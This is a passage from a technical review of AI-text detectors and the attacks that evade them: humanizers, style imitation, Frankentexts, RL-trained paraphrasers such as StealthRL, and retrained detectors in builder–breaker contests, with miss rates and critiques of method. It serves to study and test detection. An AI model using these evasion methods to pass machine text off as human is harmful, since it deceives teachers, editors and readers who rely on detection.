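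Jabarian and Imas also looked separately at passages of fewer than 50 words, without the humanizer. They excluded Originality.ai because it rejected some of these passages as too short. Pangram flagged at most 2.5% of human passages in any genre, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. Both had their highest miss rates on news written by Claude Opus 4, 22% for Pangram and 44% for GPTZero, but these percentages suggest there were only nine such passages. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of detectors for mathematical writing, also finds that Pangram 4's detection rate depends strongly on length.

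### A cap on false positives

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first choose a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept, and then compare how much AI text each detector misses under that cap. This is the same idea as comparing TPR at a fixed FPR. The table gives the lowest and highest miss rates across the four models, all on unaltered text.

| Detector | Missed at a 0.5% cap | Missed at a 1% cap |
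|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 99.7–99.9% | 99.5–99.8% |

With false positives capped at 1%, RoBERTa catches less than 1% of unaltered AI text. That is no better than flagging texts at random, so RoBERTa is useless for testing an attack.

GPTZero's 100% has a different cause. It flagged the same 0.7% of human passages, about 14 of them, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Its scores are apparently so close to all-or-nothing that it can get below 0.7% only by flagging nothing. GPTZero therefore can't meet a 0.5% cap on these texts, but it can still recognize AI writing.

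Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram meets the 0.5% cap without losing accuracy. That is right for their corpus, but they set the thresholds on the same human passages they used to measure false positives, so the rates match the caps almost automatically. The rates could exceed the caps on new human texts. They also tried a cap of 0.01%, but 1,992 passages are too few to check it, since a single false positive is already a rate of 0.05%. They didn't repeat the StealthGPT test under the caps, which would have been the fairest comparison of the detectors' resistance to evasion.

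### Expert readers against the detectors

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) compared detectors with human readers on 300 nonfiction articles, split into five batches of 30 human and 30 AI articles on the same subjects. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing did about as well as guessing. Five who often used them did much better, and these "experts" judged all five batches.

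For the last batch, Russell and colleagues asked the experts which clues they looked for, compiled the answers into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would evade a reader following the guidebook. This attack targeted these readers rather than any of the detectors. The table shows the percentage of AI articles caught in four of the batches and the percentage of human articles flagged in the last one.

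| Detector | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized | Human articles flagged, last batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert majority | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 0 |
| Pangram | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 6.7 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 100 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 3.3 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 | 56.7 | 86.7 | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| Binoculars, standard threshold | 100 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Binoculars, strict threshold | 96.7 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
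| RADAR | 66.7 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

At its strict threshold, Binoculars missed every humanized article, but it also missed 90% of the ordinary o1-pro articles. RADAR missed every article in both batches, so it provides no evidence about humanization. The results for Fast-DetectGPT, GPTZero, and Binoculars at its standard threshold are more useful because all three caught most of the ordinary o1-pro articles but fewer than half of the humanized ones. Plain paraphrasing often evaded the two likelihood-based detectors, but never GPTZero or Pangram.

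Pangram caught 27 of 30 articles, and with a sample this small, its true detection rate on such articles could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%, rather than the reported 90%. Russell and colleagues also tested a version of Pangram tuned for humanized text. It caught 29 articles but wrongly flagged three human articles instead of two. These differences are too small to show which version is better.

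The expert majority was right about all 60 articles in the last batch, even though the guidebook came from the experts' own clues. The articles were therefore still recognizable as AI writing, including those that fooled the detectors. But a majority vote can hide a weak reader. One of the five experts didn't catch any of the humanized articles. Expert reading is also expensive. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, or $10 for all five, while Jabarian and Imas put the cost of checking a news article with Pangram at about two cents.

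### A humanizer that defeated Pangram

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, does work on Pangram, in contrast to the results so far. The researchers took 642 abstracts of academic papers and had Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each. The model improved the abstract's prose for the first version, did the same with the whole paper as context for the second, and wrote a new abstract from the paper alone for the third. The researchers then humanized these versions and scored them with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero. At the threshold of 0.5 used for both, neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

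| Original abstracts from | Detector | AI versions missed | Missed after humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–15 | Pangram | 19.4% | 98.5% |
| 2013–15 | GPTZero | 44.2% | 96.0% |
| 2023–25 | Pangram | 13.5% | 96.6% |
| 2023–25 | GPTZero | 38.4% | 96.1% |

Many of the texts that the detectors missed before humanizing were abstracts that the model had only polished, and it is debatable whether those count as AI text. Pangram missed less than 3% of the abstracts that the model wrote from scratch. The starting miss rates can't explain the result. After Undetectable AI humanized the texts that each detector had caught, Pangram missed at least 96% of them and GPTZero at least 93%, based on the limits on conditional ASR.

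A lower threshold would probably not have helped Pangram either. Its mean score on the humanized recent abstracts was only 0.03 to 0.04, about what you would expect if the roughly 3% it still flagged scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

It isn't clear why Pangram did so much worse here than in the StealthGPT test. Undetectable AI may be the better humanizer, but the two tests also used different kinds of text and different versions of Pangram. Finding out which difference matters would require running both humanizers on the same texts and scoring the results with the same version of Pangram. The researchers didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some might be useless to a person trying to evade detection.

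### Imitating a particular writer

Evading a detector doesn't necessarily require a humanizer. In 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested detectors on text in which a language model imitated a real author. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, five by each of 99 authors, divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All date from before 2022, and Epoch AI checked each against an archived copy of the source.

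For each author, Epoch AI gave five passages to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked each model for a new piece in the same style. It then asked the same model to write on the same topic from a plain prompt of a few words. This produced 297 AI passages per condition. The detectors were Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's model of May 11, 2026, and Originality.ai's Turbo 3.0.2, each at its default setting.

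| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain prompt, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Style imitation, missed | 30 of 297 (10.1%) | 32 of 297 (10.8%) | 53 of 297 (17.8%) |
| – fiction | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| – blogs | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| – scientific writing | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

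The detectors missed at most 0.7% of the plainly prompted passages, so nearly all of the misses in the third row are due to the imitation. Pangram missed only one fiction imitation in 99, but Pangram and GPTZero each missed about a quarter of the scientific imitations. The overall miss rate of 10% therefore understates the problem for a scientific journal.

The highest miss rate for any genre and model was Pangram's 48% (16 of 33 passages) on scientific imitations by Gemini. With so few passages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 66%. GPTZero's highest miss rate, 36%, was also on Gemini's scientific imitations, while Originality.ai's highest, 39%, was on scientific imitations by GPT-5.5. Running both Pangram and GPTZero would help little if they missed the same passages, but their totals don't show how much the misses overlap.

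Originality.ai made more errors of both kinds. Of its 19 false alarms, 16 were on fiction, where it flagged almost 10% of the human passages. A higher threshold might reduce the false alarms, but it would also make the detector miss more of the imitations.

#### What to do with a "Mixed" verdict

Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict from Pangram or GPTZero as a miss, because every AI passage in its test was written entirely by a model. Counting "Mixed" verdicts as detections would reduce Pangram's miss rate on the imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Twelve of Pangram's 30 misses were "Mixed" verdicts, which would have given a teacher a reason to look closer.

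Acting on "Mixed" verdicts would have added no false alarms in this test, because neither detector gave that verdict to any of the 495 human passages. On the older admissions essays, however, it did add false alarms for GPTZero.

Researchers don't agree on how to treat these labels, so their miss rates for the same detector aren't always comparable. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) counts Pangram's "Likely AI" label as mixed, while other studies count it as AI. It also counts GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI. Even so, when its researchers ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles that Pangram had already labeled, the detectors disagreed on 118, including 108 that Pangram called AI and GPTZero called human.

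### When most of the words are human

The "Mixed" label matters most for texts that combine human and AI writing. In *Frankentext*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 story prompts, each with 1,500 random paragraphs from published books. The models had to write a story of about 500 words for each prompt, with 90% of the text copied word for word from the paragraphs. The researchers then ran the stories through Pangram. For comparison, when the same models wrote stories normally, Pangram labeled none of them as human.

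| Model | Share of text copied | Stories that Pangram labeled human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42% | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 7% |

Stories passed more often when they contained more human text. With 5,000 paragraphs to choose from, Gemini copied 79% of its text, and the share of stories that passed rose to 72%.

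Pham and colleagues describe these stories as misclassified, and in one sense they are, because no person composed them. But people wrote most of the words in the GPT-5 and Gemini stories, so a detector that analyzes only the text isn't clearly wrong to label them human. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the authorship of such a story depends on the definition. It is AI-generated if judged by human effort, but largely human if judged by the origin of its words.

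The measured success rate also depends on how evasion is defined. Pangram labeled up to 37% of Gemini's stories "Mixed", which may be the best description of them. Epoch AI's rule would count those as misses too, raising the share of stories that evaded Pangram from 59% to roughly 96%.

Frankentexts therefore show that Pangram often overlooks a small amount of AI text in a mostly human document, not that it fails on disguised AI writing. A plagiarism checker is the more obvious defence, although Pangram's own flagged only 10% to 21% of the stories from three of the models. Pham and colleagues expect that a checker with access to the source books would do better. The method also has drawbacks for the user. A story cost about 81 cents with Gemini, compared with less than a cent for an ordinary one, and a language model judged only 42% of GPT-5's stories coherent.

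### Products that change without notice

An outside tester can't keep a copy of a commercial detector, so a result may be out of date before anyone can check it. When Pangram released version 3.3, it said that its detector had recently been labeling some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and that the update reduced this error. Epoch AI tested the slightly later version 3.3.2, and might have found more misses if it had run the test a few weeks earlier.

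Epoch AI recorded the exact versions, but this doesn't guarantee anyone can repeat the test. The Decoder reported that after releasing Pangram 4, Pangram would keep version 3 available only until September 30, 2026. If the company kept to that date, nobody outside it can now rerun Epoch AI's test or the Undetectable AI test on the same detector.

Pangram says that its new version catches 98.83% of AI text from 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder. *IdeaLens* (2026), which introduces a detector for AI-generated ideas, reports a lower rate in an early outside test of Pangram 4. The detector caught 97.8% of the AI-written documents in one collection but only 78.5% of 200 humanized documents from it. The two figures for humanized text don't contradict each other, since one collection could be harder than the average over 13 humanizers, but the higher figure may not apply to every humanizer.

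The same test shows why an open detector is a poor substitute for a commercial one. It included EditLens-3B, which shares its name with the method Pangram has used since version 3.0 (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.1*). EditLens-3B caught 88.3% of the unaltered documents, not far behind Pangram 4, but none of the humanized ones. A researcher who used it as a stand-in for Pangram would have reported that the attack succeeded every time.

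#### The price of a large test

Researchers use such substitutes partly because commercial detectors charge for each text. According to The Decoder, Pangram 4 costs $0.05 per 100 words, up to ten times the previous price. At that rate, scoring the roughly 240,000 paraphrases used to train StealthRL would cost about $24,000 if they averaged 200 words.

Cost also limits ordinary tests of accuracy. Because of the price, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on only a sample of its web pages from a control period, which should contain almost no AI text, and cut each page to 750 words. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 pages, a very low false positive rate. But it caught only 70.8% of the AI text in a benchmark of languages other than English, so a detector that is strong on English may be much weaker in other languages even before any evasion attack.

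#### Who sets the threshold, and who runs the test

A company's default threshold reflects its view of which errors are worse. Pangram says that several of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly but cause more false alarms, so it doesn't release them. Some humanized text therefore passes Pangram because the company chose to protect human writers from false alarms. Outsiders can't measure how much, because they have no access to the internal models.

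Companies also publish comparisons with their competitors. In one, Pangram reports that its detector caught 93.66% of humanized text and GPTZero caught 34.53%. Russell and colleagues and Jabarian and Imas found the same ranking, which makes it more credible. But a company can train its detector on the humanizers it later uses in its test, and it can choose which results to publish. Independent researchers sometimes depend on the companies too, though their results aren't always flattering. One team thanked Pangram for access to its detector but found it almost ineffective against Undetectable AI.

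#### Attackers who know the detector

In most of these tests, nobody adjusted the attack after seeing how the detector responded. Epoch AI's models saw only the passages they had to imitate, and Russell and colleagues' guidebook described what human readers notice. Pham and colleagues had the model rewrite drafts that Pangram flagged, but this happened in only 6 of 100 runs with Gemini. The companies behind StealthGPT and Undetectable AI may have tuned their tools against commercial detectors, but the researchers who tested the tools couldn't tell.

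A miss rate of 1% or 10% in these tests is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. For instance, when Nicks and colleagues trained a chatbot to evade Originality.ai, the detector's detection rate fell far more than it did against StealthGPT, although the detector version and the texts were different.

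## Retrained detectors and attacks that adapt to them

A company whose detector misses humanized text can collect samples of that text and train a new version on them. The makers of the humanizer can then rework their tool to evade the new version. A test of one attack on one detector covers only one step in this exchange, and the next step may reverse the result.

In the two-feature example, attack A moved the average machine text by 1.5 standard deviations, which removed the whole difference in word choice. If the defender retrains the strong detector only on attack A's output, the detector will use sentence structure alone. The attacker can respond by moving texts the same distance in whichever direction lowers the new detector's score fastest. The table gives the share of machine texts caught at 1% FPR.

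| Machine texts | Original strong detector | Retrained on attack A |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 85% | 75% |
| Attack A | 64% | 75% |
| Attack aimed at the original detector | 32% | 25% |
| Attack aimed at the retrained detector | 38% | 20% |

An attacker who targets the detector in use gets 80% of texts past the retrained detector and 68% past the original. A tester who compared the two on attack A alone would instead conclude that retraining had helped. Retraining removed word choice from the score because attack A had made word choice useless for detection. The attack aimed at the retrained detector leaves the difference in word choice intact, but that detector ignores it. In practice, defenders usually train on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts, which limits this loss.

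### Training on humanized text

Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, describe how they retrained a detector at Pangram. They first read samples from 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and sorted the tools into three tiers by the output's fluency and faithfulness to the original. Eight tools reached the top tier, four the middle and seven the bottom, where some of the output contained invented citations or nonsense. The tiers don't measure how well a tool evades detection. To check the sorting, they had GPT-4o compare 25 samples from each tool with the originals. It rated the humanized version better 26% of the time for the top tier and less than 3% for the bottom.

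Masrour and colleagues built their baseline detector by training Mistral NeMo, a language model with about 12 billion parameters, on human and AI texts with matching topics. For the retrained version, called DAMAGE, they put both human and AI documents through top-tier humanizers and added the results to the training data, labelling the humanized human documents as human. Because the humanizer's marks then appear under both labels, they don't help distinguish AI text from human text, and the detector has to rely on traces of AI writing that survive the rewriting. Without the humanized human documents in the training data, detection of humanized text at a 5% false positive rate fell from 98.3% to 96.8%.

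The detectors were tested on student essays from collections excluded from their training. Many of the essays were by non-native speakers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Detector | AI essays caught, 5% FPR | Humanized essays caught, 5% FPR | Humanized essays caught, default threshold | Human essays flagged, default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94.2 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 5.4 |
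| GPTZero | 99.7 | 60.0 | 34.5 | 1.5 |
| Baseline | 100 | 95.7 | 73.1 | 0.3 |
| DAMAGE | 100 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 3.4 |

At the default threshold, retraining seems to have raised detection of humanized essays by 24 percentage points, but it also raised the share of human essays flagged from 0.3% to 3.4%. In the school with 950 human-written essays, that would mean about 32 false flags instead of three. When both detectors are set to a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, retraining raises detection by only 2.5 points, which still removes more than half of the baseline's misses. Masrour and colleagues don't give results at 1% FPR, which would matter more to a school.

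They also tried training on all the humanizers instead of only the top tier. Detection of humanized essays at the default threshold rose to 98.9%, but the detector then flagged 6.0% of human essays. Training on more attacks can therefore improve a detector's detection rate but make it less usable.

They also tested RADAR, which caught 3.3% of the unaltered AI essays at a 5% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the 5% that random flagging would catch. Humanizing the essays raised this to 5.1%, but this is no evidence about humanizers, because RADAR did no better than chance on the unaltered essays.

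#### Humanizers absent from training

Masrour and colleagues say that DAMAGE also detects text from humanizers it didn't train on, but they don't report a separate detection rate for such tools. They also limited their experiments to the top tier, which supplied the training data. The best evidence for their claim is that the baseline, which hadn't trained on any humanizer's text, still detected 95.7% of the humanized essays at 5% FPR. Most of the robustness at that threshold therefore came from ordinary training rather than from retraining on humanized text.

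The choice of humanizers for training may help explain why Pangram later did so well against StealthGPT and so badly against Undetectable AI. Masrour and colleagues put StealthGPT in the top tier and used top-tier tools for training. They put Undetectable AI in the bottom tier, describing its output as poorly written and in an elementary school style, and left that tier out. This explanation is uncertain because Pangram's later versions may have had different training data and the humanizers may also have changed. Testing it would require knowing which humanizers each version was trained on.

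Retraining also can't recover a signal that an attack has erased. Masrour and colleagues paraphrased text carrying SynthID, Google's watermark, and the watermark detector's TPR at 1% FPR fell from 66.5% to 1.5%, barely above its false alarm rate. A trained classifier might still recognize the paraphrases as AI writing, but it would have to use something other than the watermark.

### A company attacks its own detector

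Masrour and colleagues then built an attack on DAMAGE. They gathered humanized texts that DAMAGE had missed, paired each with the AI text it came from, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the pairs to rewrite other texts in a similar way. They tested the fine-tuned model on AI versions of 2,000 essays. DAMAGE caught all of the essays before they were rewritten, and afterward it caught 93.2% at the default threshold and 100% at the threshold for a 5% false positive rate.

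The 100% detection rate is surprising. The default threshold already flagged 3.4% of human essays, so lowering it to flag 5% was a small change, yet it caught all of the roughly 136 attacked essays that had been missed. On text from ordinary humanizers, the same change caught less than a third of the misses. Perhaps the missed attacked essays all scored just below the default threshold. If so, a slightly stronger attack might have pushed many of them below the lower threshold too. The distribution of scores would show how close they were to the thresholds.

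When a company breaks its own detector, the result is convincing because the company had no commercial reason to want it. A failed attack is harder to interpret, since the detector may be robust or the attack may have been weak. Pangram's team had better access than any outsider, including to the detector and its training data, but used little of it. They trained the attack once on earlier successes and did not use scores on the attack's own output to improve it. Those successes came from the same tier of humanizers that DAMAGE had trained on. Nicks and colleagues went further with Originality.ai by training their chatbot against it for a second round.

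Masrour and colleagues fairly describe their attack as a proof of concept. It shows that DAMAGE resists one modest attack designed with knowledge of the detector's mistakes. An attack by an independent team with the same access and a reason to want it to succeed would be a much better test.

### Builders against breakers

One way to separate attackers from defenders is a shared task, in which many research teams work on the same problem and an organizer scores their entries. In the Voight-Kampff task, teams at PAN, a series of text-analysis contests, build detectors. Teams at ELOQUENT, which evaluates language models, submit machine-written texts intended to pass as human. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) calls this a builder–breaker design.

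Neither the detector builders nor the attackers can tune their entries to the other side's exact work. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) warns builders that the test may include text from new language models and unfamiliar alterations, and detectors must run without internet access. The attackers don't have access to the detectors that will score their texts. One weakness is that the contest uses a threshold of 0.5 for every detector instead of setting each detector's threshold to give the same FPR.

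Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, trained a small Llama model to write text that gets low scores from a substitute detector. They modelled the substitute on one of the best detectors from the 2025 contest, but replaced its large language model with a smaller one to save memory. The number of texts that evaded the substitute rose from 1 of 66 before training to 65 of 66 afterwards, an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.5%.

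That figure depends on using the substitute to choose among up to ten attempts at each text. With a single attempt, 39 of 66 texts (59.1%) passed. An attacker can choose among attempts like this only with a detector that gives feedback, and the chosen texts may work better against that detector than against others.

The team's two entries came sixth and seventh against the contest's unseen detectors, and Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that their attack carried over only partially. We can't tell from the ranking how far the ASR fell, because the contest's mean score isn't the share of texts that passed. But near-total success on one substitute was not enough to win, even though the substitute resembled a leading detector and had done very well on the previous year's validation data.

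### What survived retraining in 2026

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, included retraining in their test. They applied the method that had won the 2025 contest to text from four language models. Between 57% and 99% of the resulting texts passed a RoBERTa detector trained on the 2025 contest data, even though that detector had an AUROC of 0.9994 on validation texts.

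They then trained a larger RoBERTa model on texts produced by several evasion methods, including the 2025 winner. They scored each text with a version of the model that had not trained on texts of the same genre. The winning method's ASR fell to 2.5% or less for all four language models. In a stricter test, they left the winning method out of training, and its ASR on text from Claude Opus was still only 1.5%. However, the detector had still trained on each of the method's two main ingredients separately.

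These results show that a defender can close off a known method with little effort, but they leave the strength of the retrained detector in doubt. Galat and Rizoiu report that the winning method's texts evaded it 50 to 74 percentage points less often than plain machine texts did. This implies that the retrained detector missed between 51% and 77% of the plain texts, which would be strange because its training data included plain texts too. The paper doesn't directly give the detection rate on plain texts. If the implied rates are right, the retrained detector recognized disguised texts much better than it recognized ordinary machine writing.

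#### Text far from the training data

Galat and Rizoiu next tried making the text unlike anything in the detector's training data. Their most successful attempt used a historical prose style, and 79.8% of the texts passed the stricter version of the retrained detector. They then added about 1,000 passages of real historical prose to the human examples, predicting that the ASR would fall to 20% or less, but it rose to 84.6%.

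Their explanation is that the new examples widened the range of writing the detector accepts as human without teaching it to separate real historical prose from machine imitations. This seems right, because the added passages all had the same label. Masrour and colleagues avoided this problem by adding humanized text under both labels. Galat and Rizoiu did not retrain a detector on the historical-style attack's own output, the kind of retraining that had defeated the 2025 winner. The 84.6% therefore shows that one obvious repair failed, but not that the attack would survive this kind of retraining.

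The detectors' training data also changed which attacks looked strong. Galat and Rizoiu tested some of the new attacks on three detectors trained only on the 2025 contest data, using text from Claude Opus on the same 20 topics. The table compares the mean ASR on those three with the ASR on the retrained detector whose training data included historical prose.

| Kind of text | Three detectors without retraining | Retrained detector |
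|---|---|---|
| Historical style | 19% | 84.6% |
| Very simplified language | 93% | 0% |
| Unusual narrative form | 98% | 65% |

A tester with only the first three detectors would dismiss the historical style and see simplified language as the main threat, while a tester with only the retrained detector would conclude the opposite. The unusual narrative form did well against the retrained detector as well as the first three, so it is better evidence of a weakness that the detectors share.

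The test covered 20 topics and one language model, and the attackers trained the detectors themselves. Galat and Rizoiu report an FPR of at most 4% for one of their retrained detectors on human texts from the contest. They give no FPR for the version with historical prose, so its 84.6% can't be compared fairly with an ASR measured at 1% FPR.

### How much the attacker knows

Research on image classifiers offers a more systematic way to test adaptation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. They ran the tests at three levels of attacker knowledge, in a fixed order.

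An attacker with no knowledge is unaware that the detector exists. An attacker with full knowledge has the detector and all its parameters. An attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the detector nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data and hopes that an attack that fools the substitute will also fool the real detector.

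| Attacker's knowledge | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | The detector is not robust, and better-informed attackers should succeed too | The detector catches attackers who ignore it, so test full knowledge next |
| Full | An attacker with the detector can evade it, so test limited knowledge next | The detector may be robust, provided the attack was a good one |
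| Limited | Keeping the detector secret gives little protection | Secrecy helps against this attack |

The full-knowledge case comes before the limited-knowledge case because it is easier for the attacker. If a well-designed attack fails when the attacker has the detector itself, it should also fail when the attacker has only a substitute.

Two of the ten methods relied on retraining with altered images. On handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of new altered images from an attacker who knew nothing about the defences. An attacker with full knowledge evaded both every time, with only about 10% more alteration than undefended images needed. An attacker with limited knowledge, who used a substitute trained on separate data, still succeeded 98% of the time. Testing only against the attacker with no knowledge would have made both defences look nearly perfect.

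The result at the first level also depends on how strong the attack is. Another detection method caught 99% of images from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was also designed without regard to the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the attack images, but only while wrongly flagging 28% of untouched ones.

Even an attacker who knows exactly how a detector works may design a weak attack. One detector measured how much a classifier's outputs varied when parts of the network were switched off at random. It still caught 60% of the images altered by the first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it. They found that the way they combined the classifier and detector scores had made the search difficult, and after they changed it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have overestimated the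 detector's robustness. Pangram may have overestimated DAMAGE's robustness for the same reason, since it tried only one attack.

These rules need adjusting for text. An image attacker can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel will affect the score, whereas a text attacker has to replace whole words and keep the meaning. When a full-knowledge attack on a text detector fails, the reason may therefore be a poor search more often than a robust detector. Evaluators also need to test the detector on unaltered machine text before the first level, to rule out a weak detector.

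Once a detector has passed that earlier test, a single successful attack can show that it is not robust, even if the attack is not adaptive. Undetectable AI's success against Pangram shows this for the version tested, at least on academic abstracts. Pangram missed little of StealthGPT's output, but that result does not show whether it would withstand attackers who know more about the detector.

### Errors in both directions

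Testing only a fixed, weak detector overstates how well an attack works. Some of the texts would have passed without alteration, and a retrained detector might catch many of the rest. The 2025 winning method got up to 99% of texts past a detector that had never trained on such methods, but at most 2.5% past one that had.

Testing only a fixed attack overstates the detector's strength. If Galat and Rizoiu had stopped at the 2025 method, the retrained detector would have looked almost unbeatable, but an attack in a different style got most of its texts past it. The two errors can occur in the same study, because a weak detector may fail on plain text and still catch the one attack it was trained on.

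Retraining a detector in a laboratory also doesn't reveal what other defenders have done. On the 2026 contest's scoreboard, where lower scores are better for the attacker, an entry based mostly on the unusual narrative form came first with 0.144. An entry that appears, from its name, to use the 2025 winning method came third with 0.197, and one apparently named after the historical-style attack came ninth with 0.499. If those names are accurate, the 2025 method still worked well against the contest's detectors, although retraining had seemingly defeated it, and the historical-style attack did much worse despite having survived retraining.

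## What an attack does to meaning and to human writing

An attack success rate (ASR) counts every altered text that the detector accepts as human-written, even if the text's meaning has changed. A student whose paraphrased essay evades the detector may still fail the assignment if the paraphrasing filled it with mistakes. The ASR also leaves out texts written by people, which may also have been run through a paraphrasing tool or contain stray characters.

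### How much StealthRL changes the meaning

Ranganath and Ramesh measured the quality of each attack's output as well as its evasion.

| Attack | Embedding similarity | Two-way entailment | Perplexity | Judged quality (1–5) | Judged similarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.991 | 26.7 | – | – |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.974 | 0.967 | 24.6 | 3.78 | 4.06 |
| Adversarial Paraphrasing | 0.973 | 0.965 | 28.3 | 3.77 | 4.02 |
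| AuthorMist | 0.958 | 0.829 | 18.9 | 3.15 | 3.70 |
| Look-alike letters | 0.923 | 0.847 | 146.4 | 1.97 | 2.92 |
| StealthRL | 0.901 | 0.316 | 148.7 | 2.51 | 2.64 |

To measure embedding similarity, a model called E5 converts each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Each list has to represent a whole text and mostly reflects its subject, so "The drug helped children but not adults" and "The drug helped adults but not children" would probably score close to 1. Ranganath and Ramesh don't report what two different texts on one subject would score, so it is hard to tell whether StealthRL's 0.901 is high or low. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives such reference points for a different similarity measure, on which random paragraphs from the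 same book score 0.09 and two human translations of the same passage average 0.76.

Two-way entailment is a stricter test. A model estimates the probability that the paraphrase must be true if the original is, then does the same in reverse, and the score is the lower of the two. A paraphrase therefore scores low if it drops or adds a claim. StealthRL's average of 0.316 could mean that about a third of its texts kept their meaning completely or that most kept it partly. The measure also makes mistakes, since swapping in look-alike letters changes no words but still lowered the score to 0.847.

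The judged scores support the entailment result, though. A small OpenAI language model, gpt-5-nano, rated 500 texts from each attack without seeing the attack's name. StealthRL averaged 2.64 for similarity, where 3 means important details differ and 2 means most of the meaning is gone, even though the model was told to rate meaning generously. On the quality scale, 3 means stiff but understandable and 2 means unnatural phrasing often distracts the reader.

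StealthRL's high perplexity shows that its wording is unusual, but not necessarily bad. AuthorMist had the lowest perplexity, yet its output was judged lower in quality than a plain paraphrase.

Ranganath and Ramesh conclude that StealthRL's texts are more readable than those with look-alike letters. This is true for software, which reads the character codes, but a person would probably prefer the version with look-alike letters because it looks almost the same as the original text.

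StealthRL's training offered little reward for preserving meaning. Raising embedding similarity from 0.90 to 0.97 added only 0.007 to the reward, while improving the evasion score by one standard deviation added 1.

The attack may still work while doing less damage to the text. In the small run that Ranganath and Ramesh used to choose the reward weights, the paraphrases had an embedding similarity of 0.973 and a judged quality of 4.10, and 95% still passed the detectors on average. But that run left out the MAGE detector. An attack may evade weak detectors while barely changing the text, but need to damage it much more to evade a strong one.

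### Counting only texts that keep their meaning

Ranganath and Ramesh define the attacker's goal as passing the detector while staying above a minimum similarity to the original, but their ASR checks only whether the text passes. A count that checks both could be called the usable ASR. Write m(x, x′) for a measure of how well the attacked text x′ keeps the meaning of the original x, and δ for the minimum acceptable value. Then:

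usable ASR = (number of texts with f(x′) < τ and m(x, x′) ≥ δ) ÷ (number of texts)

To combine this with conditional ASR, a tester would count only texts that the detector caught before the attack. Multiplying the ordinary ASR by the share of texts that keep their meaning would not give the same answer, because the most damaged texts may also be the most likely to evade the detector.

Published averages can still set an upper limit on usable ASR. Entailment scores can't be negative, so if StealthRL's texts average 0.316, at most 35% of them can score 0.9 or higher (0.316 ÷ 0.9). With 0.9 as the minimum score, StealthRL's usable ASR on MAGE is therefore at most 35%, compared with an ordinary ASR of 91.1%. AuthorMist's is also at most 35%, because only 34.9% of its texts passed MAGE. StealthRL's lead over AuthorMist on this detector might disappear if only usable texts counted. With a minimum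 of 0.5, StealthRL's limit rises to 63%, so a tester should choose the minimum before seeing the results.

An attack can also be trained to meet a minimum similarity score. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a minimum of 0.85 on BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts in context. Training for evasion alone gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 89.5% against MAGE, but the paraphrases fell below the minimum. Training with the minimum gave an ASR of 72.5%. A plain paraphrase met the minimum but had an ASR of only 3.0%. The attack was trained on MAGE's own scores, so these results don't show that it transfers to other detectors, but they suggest that an attack can evade a strong detector with less damage to meaning than training for evasion alone causes.

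BERTScore may be too lenient to show whether an attack preserves meaning. StealthRL's texts averaged 0.868, above 0.85, despite their poor entailment. But the score may be calculated differently in the two papers, since plain paraphrases averaged 0.926 in one and 0.854 in the other.

### Making the same edit to human text

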